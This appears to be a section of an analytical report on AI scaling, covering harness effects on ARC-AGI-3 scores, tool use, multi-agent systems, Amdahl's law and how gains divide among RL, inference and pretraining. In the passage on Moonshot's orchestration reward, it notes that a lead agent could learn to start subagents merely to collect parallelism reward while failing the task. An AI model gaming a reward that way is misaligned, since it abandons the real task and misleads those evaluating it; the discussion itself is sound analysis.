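The software around a model can matter a lot even when it adds no new tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported results for the model on two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort.

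| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Extra inference cannot explain this gap. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49 percent fewer tokens in total with the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

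The costs also fell as reasoning effort rose, most consistently on the adapter. Reasoning adds to the cost of each move, but a model that thinks more probably wastes fewer moves, so thinking can partly replace interaction.

The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from the same model on the same benchmark. Only the testing method differed, so the gap doesn't represent progress over time. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

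OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and sells the interface that provides these settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

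ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

Better memory is a one-off improvement, because a harness that already keeps all the reasoning can't keep any more. We also can't tell from these results whether the adapter changes how much scores improve with reasoning effort, because its scores are all close to 100 percent.

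EdgeBench found much smaller effects from changing the scaffold. Expanding Opus 4.8's context from 200,000 to a million tokens added 4 to 6 points. Two methods for keeping agents working towards a goal added less than a point to GPT-5.5's average and 1.5 to 6 points to GPT-5.4's. The agents in these tests could already save files and resume their work, so a better scaffold had less to fix. Changing the scaffold seems to help most when the old one was preventing the model from using abilities it already had.

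ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together and does not compare them directly with those of its human players, who had no such software.

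### Where tool use belongs

Giving a model access to a tool often produces a large gain, because more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact or, in any realistic amount, replace a long calculation. But the gain occurs only once, so tool access is not a dimension of scaling.

Making more tool calls is best counted as inference compute, because it uses more tokens per task and its benefit levels off. But tokens used to read a new page can't simply be exchanged for tokens used to think, so anyone who plots performance against inference compute should also report which tools the agent had and how many calls it made.

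Models learn to use tools well through training. AgentFounder learned this largely through continued pretraining, and other models through RL. This ability helps explain why one agent benefits from a hundred tool calls and another stops after fifteen, but developers still improve it by scaling data and training compute.

Interaction has not been shown to be a separate axis of scaling. EdgeBench's continuous runs are the best evidence that it is, because they beat repeated attempts in the same amount of time. But Liu and colleagues let tokens rise with calls, and EdgeBench's law relates performance to hours, so neither isolates the effect of interaction. If accuracy kept rising as interactions increased a hundredfold at a fixed number of tokens, that would be a good reason to count interaction as a new axis. Until someone shows this, it makes more sense to treat interaction as an input to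 inference that is especially valuable when the agent can learn something from the environment.

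## Several models working on one task

In a multi-agent system, several model instances work on the same task. They are often copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and the text they have processed so far. The group can outperform a single agent because it divides the work well, or simply because it uses more compute.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a user wants a table of the board members of 40 companies. There are four common ways to put several agents on the job:

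- Independent attempts: each agent fills in the whole table without seeing the others' work, and a vote or a checker decides which answers to keep.
- A lead agent with subagents: the lead agent gives each subagent some of the companies, then assembles their reports into one table.
- Peers: each agent fills in the table, reads the others' versions and revises its own, often for several rounds. Researchers call this debate.
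- A mixture of models: different models take different roles, such as a strong model that leads and cheaper ones that search. A mixture can use any of the other three arrangements.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives examples from real products. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro run several instances on the same task. Anthropic's Claude Research splits a question among agents that search separately, so they cannot interfere with one another. Instances of Claude Code are harder to coordinate because they may edit the same files.

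The arrangements also differ in how many messages they need. A lead agent with 10 subagents sends 10 sets of instructions and reads 10 reports. Ten peers that all read one another's work exchange 90 messages per round, and 20 peers exchange 380.

### What a group gains and loses

Dividing the work gives each agent a shorter context. A single agent that makes the 20 tool calls from the earlier example, with 5,000 tokens per result, processes more than a million input tokens. If four subagents make five calls each, they process about 300,000 in total. The lead agent then reads four short reports instead of 100,000 tokens of web pages, so it has less irrelevant material to distract it.

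The subagents can also work at the same time, which shortens the wait. If they try different approaches, one may succeed where the others fail. And one agent may notice a mistake that another missed in its own answer.

Each of these benefits has a drawback. No agent in the group has read everything, and a subagent that condenses 25,000 tokens into a 500-token report may leave out a detail that another agent needs. Writing and reading messages takes tokens that a single agent could use on the task. Errors can also spread. If the lead agent misunderstands the question, all its subagents will work on the wrong problem, and their reports may be so consistent that nobody notices the mistake.

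### Amdahl's law

Some parts of a task have to happen in order. In the example, the lead agent must plan before the subagents can search, and it can only assemble the table after they finish. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up from n workers when a share s of the work is serial:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a single agent takes 100 minutes to do a task and 20 percent of the work is serial. Ten agents still need 20 minutes for the serial part, but they finish the other 80 minutes of work in 8 minutes. The task takes 28 minutes in total, so the speed-up is about 3.6. Adding more agents can't bring the time below 20 minutes, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

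The law assumes coordination takes no time. The last column of the table adds one minute for each agent after the first, roughly the time a lead agent might need to instruct that agent and read its report.

| Agents | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Speed-up with one minute of coordination per extra agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

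With this small overhead, about nine agents are best, and a hundred take longer than one.

The limit of 5 applies to a task of fixed size. If the user asks about 400 companies instead of 40, searching grows from 80 to 800 minutes, while planning and assembly may still take about 20. The serial share then falls to 2.4 percent, and the limit rises to 41. Large groups are therefore most useful for broad tasks, where the extra work can be split into separate pieces.

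Amdahl's law describes how long a task takes, not its cost or the quality of the result. Ten agents that finish in 28 minutes have done at least as much total work as the single agent did in 100 minutes, and all of that work has to be paid for.

### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because text beyond 200,000 tokens is cut off. It usually starts three to five subagents at once, each with its own assignment. The subagents search the web and report back, and the lead agent decides whether to send out more. When it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

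On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. The advantage was greatest on questions that split into many separate searches. For example, the multi-agent system found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

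The group also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Epoch AI divides these figures and concludes that the group uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Both figures are averages from general use, so the ratio on the evaluation may have been different.

Anthropic itself attributes the success of such groups mainly to the larger number of tokens they can put into a task. In its analysis of results on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent.

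This suggests that much of the 90.2 percent came from extra inference, but it doesn't show how much. BrowseComp is a different test from the internal evaluation, and a correlation between tokens and success doesn't establish that a single agent would have done as well with 3.75 times the tokens. A single agent may also be unable to use that many, because if it has to read material from dozens of companies, its context can fill up long before it finishes. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have had to give the single agent the same number of tokens and a way to summarise its history and continue.

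Some of the system's early failures came from how the lead agent delegated work. It sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic fixed much of this by adding rules to the prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research can use more than 10 subagents.

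### A controlled comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the difference in budget. Their paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, is the Google and MIT study mentioned earlier, in which the effect of using a group depended heavily on the task. The first version, from December 2025, tested nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, each in five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A revision added two benchmarks and 80 configurations.

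Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, a lead agent with subagents, peers, and a hybrid in which subagents report to a lead agent but can also message each other. They gave each arrangement the same prompts, tools and total number of reasoning steps, so each agent in a group got fewer steps than the agent working alone.

The table gives the average success rate across models.

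| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
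| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Groups of peers scored highest on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7 percent) and Workbench (66.4 percent). Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a group was close to zero.

The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. On Finance Agent, a single agent looked through news and company filings one after another and covered neither in depth. The group gave news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and business operations to a third, and the lead agent combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. The group gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, which then exchanged many messages about a job that one agent could have finished in that time.

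Kim and colleagues found that groups made about 23 percent fewer factual errors on average when a lead agent or peers checked the work. But the overall success rate was almost the same for a single agent (46.6 percent) as for a lead agent with subagents (46.3 percent), so the drawbacks of coordination roughly offset the benefits of checking.

The study may underestimate groups of agents with larger token budgets. Its agents used only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, far fewer than agents now use on long research or programming tasks, and dividing that budget between several agents leaves each with very little. The independent agents also had no vote or checker, because the software just joined their outputs together. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about the repeated sampling that people use in practice.

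Third, the budgets may not have been equal in total tokens. A single agent and a lead agent with subagents succeeded equally often, but the paper's measure of success per thousand tokens is about three times as high for the single agent. With equal token totals, the two values should have been nearly identical. Perhaps the matched budget left out some of the tokens used for coordination. If so, the groups had more compute than the single agent, and a fair comparison would make them look worse.

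How often groups help depends on how many tasks are like Finance Agent. Epoch AI believes that most economically valuable tasks split into parts that need little shared context, and cites programming as a leading example of work that can justify the cost. Anthropic said in 2025 that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can really run in parallel than research does. The SWE-bench Verified results support Anthropic's view, since every group did slightly worse than a single agent. But each of those tasks is a single repair, and a project with a hundred separate repairs would be much easier to divide.

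### From a scaling principle to a rule of thumb

The first version of the study presented its results as "quantitative scaling principles". One was that when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, adding agents tends to bring little benefit or make results worse. This makes sense because coordination adds overhead on every task, while extra agents can only help on tasks that the single agent would have failed.

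*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is the final version of the study and covers all 260 configurations. It calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". On the two added benchmarks, the rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94 percent).

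Other claims became weaker as the data grew. The formula for predicting success explained 51 percent of the variation in held-out results in the first version, but only 37 percent in the final one. It still picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations. The first version also highlighted the poor performance of groups on tasks with many tools. This effect was no longer statistically reliable once the revision accounted for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble each other. The single agent's success rate remained the best predictor.

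Even the 45 percent threshold has exceptions. Single agents averaged 62.9 percent on Workbench, yet groups of peer agents still did better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged 34.4 percent, yet adding a lead agent made the results worse. Part of the pattern may also be chance. Each configuration on the two added benchmarks ran on only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. If a single agent scores above the threshold by luck, a group will look worse by comparison even if adding agents makes no real difference.

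The study reports that independent agents "amplify errors" 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate of how much extra work comes from coordination failures found in the records of the runs. The effect on final results was far smaller. Single agents failed on about 53 percent of tasks and independent agents on 63 percent, which is 1.2 times as many.

### Mixing different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of different models might produce a correct answer to more problems. Whether the group beats sampling the best model repeatedly depends on how the final answer is chosen.

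Suppose there are ten problems. Model A always solves problems 1 to 6, and model B always solves problems 4 to 8. Running A twice solves six problems. Running each model once produces a correct answer to eight, so the mixture does better if a perfect checker picks between the answers. Without a checker, the user has to guess whenever the models disagree. Both models solve three of the problems, and guessing gets half of the five that only one model solves, for an average of 5.5, which is fewer than A solves alone.

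Kim and colleagues tested mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. Their teams made up only of strong models are the closest comparison to running the best model repeatedly, although the members of those teams also communicated. This table shows the results for peers:

| Developer | Strong models only | Strong and weak models mixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 53% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 47% |
| Google | 43% | 42% |

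The seemingly large gain for Anthropic's models did not generalize. In 13 mixed configurations, some of which combined models from different developers, teams of peers scored an average of 2 points higher than strong models alone. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the stronger model in each mixture. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower than teams of strong models.

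In teams with a lead agent, strong subagents mattered more than a strong leader. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak leader and strong subagents scored 42 percent, compared with 32 percent when all the agents were strong. Anthropic's Research system instead puts its stronger model in the lead. That may be the right choice for cost, since the subagents do most of the reading, but the 90.2 percent result does not show that it performs best.

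This evidence is thin and comes from one benchmark. It gives developers little reason to expect that adding different models will keep improving results unless they have a good way to recognise the right answer.

### Training models to work together

Most of these groups rely on prompts that tell each agent what to do. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would stop relying on such prompts, just as they no longer need to tell models to "think step by step". It expected developers to use RL to teach models when to start other agents, how to divide the work and how to resolve conflicts, and thought major announcements were plausible within a year or two.

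Epoch AI links this prediction to Noam Brown's view that multi-agent RL research should follow the Bitter Lesson. The Bitter Lesson is computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. For groups of agents, this means that trial and error with enough compute should find better ways to cooperate than a programmer would by assigning roles by hand.

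Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was an early example. According to its announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents, without predefined roles, across up to 1,500 tool calls and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. If the 4.5-fold speedup came from a task that used all 100 subagents, Amdahl's law would imply that about 21 percent of the work was serial and that the hundredth subagent added almost no speed.

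*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) sets out the reward that Moonshot uses to train the lead agent:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

- r_perf measures the result of the task.
- r_parallel rewards a real speed-up over doing the work in sequence.
- r_finish rewards the lead agent when all the subagents it started complete their work.
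- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that fall to zero during training.

The two extra rewards encourage the lead agent to try working in parallel, but if they stayed in place, it could learn to start subagents just to collect them. For example, if both weights are 0.1, a run that fails the task but keeps many subagents busy could still earn 0.2. Once the weights reach zero, the same run would earn nothing. Moonshot has not published enough detail about its data and training for others to reproduce the method or find out how much each part of the reward contributed.

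Running many agents at once does not guarantee a large speed-up. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the average number of subagents running at the same time and how much time the group saves compared with doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The speed-up also depends on how well the lead agent avoids waiting and repeated work.

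### Trained groups on an equal inference budget

The best evidence that trained cooperation beats simple voting comes from *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which compares arrangements that each generate four responses per problem. In debate, two agents answer, then revise after reading each other's answers. In mixture-of-agents, three agents answer and a fourth combines the results, although all four start as copies of the same model. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

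| Model | Arrangement | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Vote among four answers | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Mixture-of-agents | 20.2 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Debate | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Vote among four answers | 34.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Mixture-of-agents | 32.7 | 43.1 |
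| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Debate | 30.8 | 45.6 |

Voting beat debate with both models before RL training, but afterward debate beat voting by 2 points with Llama and 5 with Qwen. Models trained only to work alone apparently made poor use of each other's answers, and RL improved this.

The budgets were equal only for inference. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent on its own set of eight GPUs, so the groups may have used considerably more training compute than the single model used for voting. Debate also depended heavily on a reward bonus for agents that did better than their own past average. Without it, Qwen's debate score fell from 45.6 to 36.6, well below voting. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a stronger model may leave less for a second agent to correct.

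In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent and its subagents together for broad research, using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for all of them. The lead agent can only delegate, and the subagents do all the searching. During training, every agent in a group receives the same advantage, based on the group's final answer. The software averages over the agents so that a run doesn't count for more because it has more subagents.

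The task is to fill in a table with facts from the web. The score, item F1, combines the share of the correct entries that the system finds with the share of its entries that are correct.

| Model | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, without this training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| The same model after RL | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Using subagents added 11 to 12 points whether or not the agents had been trained with RL, and the training itself added 8 to 9 points with or without subagents. So in this experiment RL improved the agents' performance but hardly changed how much they gained from working as a group. Broad research is easy to divide, so there may be less to learn about coordination than in debate.

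The trained group came close to DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that scored 41.3 percent as a single agent. DeepSeek-R1 was better at getting whole rows of the table right, with 20.7 percent against 15.3 percent. Xu and colleagues did not give the single agents the same compute as the groups, so part of the improvement probably comes from the extra searching that subagents make possible.

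### Whether cooperation improves with scale

If better models automatically became better team members, developers could improve groups of models just by scaling pretraining and ordinary RL. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 41 Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters. The study compared scores on mathematics, coding and science with scores on both questions about people's beliefs and emotions and 198 questions about coordination games.

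Between the first and third generations of Qwen, models with about 8 billion parameters improved from 23 to 64 percent on the ordinary tasks, but only from 44 to 55 percent on tests of understanding others. On the coordination games, models of this size made little progress from Qwen 1 to Qwen 2.5, staying between 20 and 35 percent. Models that were better at ordinary tasks tended to be better at coordination, but with diminishing returns and a lot of variation.

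Hu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that developers will have to train for cooperation directly. The clearest comparisons are between model generations of similar size, so they show the effect of changed training more than of scale. Developers focus on improving mathematics and coding scores, so it is not surprising that skills they did not target improved less. The tests also use questions and answers rather than having agents share a job. A lead agent that hands out web searches needs to write clear instructions, but may gain little from guessing a partner's emotions.

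### Performance against the number of agents

Researchers have now measured how performance changes with the number of agents in some small groups. Kim and colleagues tested groups of 1 to 9 agents with two Google models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance improved up to 7 agents and then declined. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, peers performed best in a smaller group, and groups with a lead agent gained little from having more than 5 agents.

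The amount of communication helps explain why. Across their arrangements, the total number of turns grew with the number of agents, n, roughly as follows:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a large group therefore multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula gives 69 turns for 6 agents and 157 for 10, compared with the 7 that a single agent actually took. If the total budget stays the same, each turn has to become much shorter. But the formula comes from averages over a few very different arrangements, and its estimate for three agents is well above the 11 turns that three independent agents needed. It suggests that groups that communicate a lot will need many more turns as they grow, but it does not apply to every group.

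By contrast, Xu and colleagues report that their trained system kept improving as they added subagents, while giving a single agent more turns soon stopped helping. Their subagents never communicate with each other, and each new one adds to the total budget, whereas Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget. A user willing to pay for more agents may therefore see steady gains on a broad task, but would do better with fewer agents if the budget were fixed.

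Neither curve extends to the thousands of agents in OpenAI's swarm.

### Groups of agents and the four tests

It is easy to add agents without retraining the model, but hard to vary their number independently of inference compute. Total compute rises with the number of agents if each keeps its own budget. If the total is fixed, each agent gets less compute as more are added, and beyond some number the agents cannot finish anything useful. Coordination skill can improve separately, but developers improve it through RL, and RL compute already counts under another axis.

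Predictions of how well a group of agents will perform are weak. The best formula from Kim and colleagues explains little more than a third of the variation in success, and it is more useful for choosing how to arrange agents than for forecasting what another hundred would add. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speed-up, but only if it is known how much of the task must be done in sequence.

The case for groups is strongest on the separate-constraint test, because a single agent's writing speed is limited. At 100 tokens per second, an agent produces about 8.6 million tokens a day. It would take almost four months to finish a job that requires a billion tokens, while a hundred agents could finish in little more than a day if the work divided perfectly. For jobs of that size, parallel agents may be the only practical way to use that much compute. But independent attempts also run in parallel,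 so this advantage doesn't depend on cooperation.

With equal compute, whether several models outperform one depends on the task. Groups did much better on financial analysis and much worse on sequential planning, and trained debate beat voting by a few points when training compute was not counted. No published result shows the advantage growing as a group gets larger with the same total compute. The gains reported for Anthropic's system (90.2 percent) and WideSeek-R1 don't show this, because both groups had more compute available. For now, it makes more sense to treat multi-agent systems as a way of using inference compute, especially on broad tasks with a deadline, than as a separate dimension of scaling.

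## How much each axis has contributed to recent gains

Experiments can show that an input raises capability without showing how much it contributed to the models people use. Since 2024, developers have increased RL, reasoning length and tool use at the same time, and have often changed the pretrained model too. Estimates of what drove the gains differ widely, partly because some count the same improvement under different names.

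### What an attribution requires

To separate the effects of RL and inference, an experimenter needs four measurements using the same base model, tools and prompts. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Short answers | Long chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40 | 44 |
| After RL | 46 | 74 |

The total gain is 34 points. If the experimenter adds RL first, RL contributes 6 points and longer reasoning contributes 28. If longer reasoning comes first, it contributes 4 points and RL contributes 30. Both calculations are correct. Only 10 of the 34 points can clearly be attributed to one input, because the other 24 appear only when the model has both.

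Adding a third input, such as a larger pretrained model, doubles the number of measurements to eight. Shen and colleagues could vary pretraining and RL separately because their chess models were small. A large developer could do something similar with its own models, but outsiders see only the finished models. A new release usually combines changes to the base model, the training data, the RL and the default amount of thinking, and developers rarely say which base model they started from.

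Even a controlled result may apply only to models of similar strength. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens* (2026) compared ways of helping an agent stuck during a task. Extra computation had an effect of 0.131 for the weakest model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 0.101 for the 32-billion-parameter version. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. Extra information lost much less of its value with stronger models and was the most useful help for five of the six models. Strong models have less room to improve because they solve more of these tasks unaided, but the pattern also held when situations were matched for difficulty.

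### Ord's case for inference

In October 2025, Ord argued that most of the gain from reasoning models came from the extra tokens they use. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, its probable starting point, using Epoch AI's data on their scores and the length of their answers. His method has four steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's score at several thinking budgets against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
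2. Use the line to estimate what the reasoning model would score with as few tokens as the older model used.
3. Subtract the older model's actual score. The difference is the gain from RL at equal length.
4. Attribute the rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, to inference.

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
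|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Users pay for about 30 times as many tokens to get the full gain on MATH. Scores can't rise above 100 percent, so the trend line must eventually flatten. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from RL was still much smaller than the gain from inference.

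Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an earlier analysis of the same two models, attributed the gain about equally to RL training and longer thinking. It estimated that reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is a factor of about three for each. To isolate the effect of training, it compared the older model with 3.7 Sonnet when extended thinking was switched off. But even then, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ord's method improves on this by attributing the benefit of those extra tokens to inference instead of RL.

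The shares credited to RL and inference also depend on which is counted first. The invented table uses Ord's MATH figures, 6 points for RL and 28 for inference, for the route that adds RL first. His data do not include the top right cell, the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens. If that model would have gained only a few points, as seems likely, then most of the 28 points he assigns to inference required RL. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use longer chains. His percentages therefore help work out how much of the gain users have to pay for on every task, but they do not establish that a developer could have got most of it without RL.

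The two Claude models also may not share a base model. Ord correctly points out that if 3.7 Sonnet started from a better one, the true gain from RL at equal length would be even smaller than he estimates. But a better base might also make long reasoning more productive, and his method would count that improvement as a gain from inference. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one developer, at the very start of the reasoning era. Ord wanted to know how a further tenfold increase in RL would change the curve, but outsiders cannot measure this because each new release includes other improvements.

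### Larger tasks and higher prices

Token use can also rise because models are taking on larger tasks, which is less worrying. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who drew this distinction, counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to what a person would cost to do the same task.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an old model can do one-hour tasks for $5. Three possible successors can all do four-hour tasks, but at different prices:

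| Model | Task | Human cost | Model cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| Successor A | 4 hours | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| Successor B | 4 hours | $400 | $60 | 15% |
| Successor C | 4 hours | $400 | $200 | 50% |

A costs four times as much per task as the old model, entirely because the task is four times as long. B costs 12 times as much, a factor of 4 from the longer task and 3 from the increase in its cost as a share of the human cost. C costs 40 times as much, with factors of 4 and 10. If the next generation repeats A's improvement, it will do 16-hour tasks for $80 each, still 5 percent of the human cost. If it repeats C's, each task will cost $8,000, compared with $1,600 for a person.

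Greenblatt expects each model to have a range of tasks over which its cost rises roughly in line with the human cost, with much poorer returns to extra spending beyond that range. He suspects that progress in 2025 mostly extended the range, but he thinks some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost.

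He illustrated this view with invented curves, and the real data are hard to interpret. In comments on the Redwood Research post, Ord replied that METR's cost curves for several OpenAI models cross, so the newer model is not always cheaper for tasks of a given length. He added that the point at which a model gives the best value can become more expensive per hour of human work. Greenblatt answered that these curves come from stopping an agent early, not from asking it to do its best on a small budget, so an agent that finishes an essential part just before the end will look useless at any lower budget. Ord agreed that this was a good point.

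AISI's rough figures are harder to reconcile with a constant share. A task 60 times as long takes about 1,000 times as many tokens, or about 17 times as many per hour of human work. But these figures compare short and long tasks rather than successive models, so a new model could still do the long tasks more cheaply than the last one did. Deciding between Ord and Greenblatt would require knowing the lowest cost at which each generation of models can do tasks of each length.

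### How long the extra cost lasts

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that RL often helps by making longer outputs productive, and that users then pay for those outputs every time. But it disagrees about how long the cost lasts, because it estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

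Part of the decline comes from training smaller models on the expensive reasoning of larger ones. Gains that come from inference when a model is released can therefore come from training in later models. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, and new chips and better serving software lower the price of each token.

In Epoch AI's example, an AI model can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the fastest rate of decline, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job still costs $2,000 after two years. The high price is therefore temporary for users who can wait, but those who always want the newest capability keep paying high initial prices.

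Benchmark data may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Models below a certain size also probably can't be good general agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen at a similar rate, 5 to 10 times a year, and attributes this to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. Some of the price drop may therefore come from competition between sellers rather than from more efficient models.

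### OpenAI and the claim of a single base model

According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made 18 months of gains on a single base model, GPT-4o, through post-training and RL compute alone. If that is right, OpenAI's recent history would be a clearer test of post-training. GPT-4o's November 2024 version scores 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and GPT-5 scores 150, so OpenAI would have gained about 21 points without a new base model.

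SemiAnalysis states this as fact and cites no source alongside the claim. It had argued in June 2025 that RL was the critical path to better models, and it presents OpenAI's progress as confirmation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* partly supports the claim, since it describes GPT-5 as the result of more post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, but that smaller model might not be GPT-4o.

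Epoch AI has also called it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1. If so, roughly 8 of the 18 points between GPT-4o and o3 came before o3's reasoning training, since GPT-4.1 scores about 138 and o3 about 147. But GPT-4.1 could be GPT-4o with better post-training, in which case SemiAnalysis could still be right about the base model. OpenAI has not published enough to settle this.

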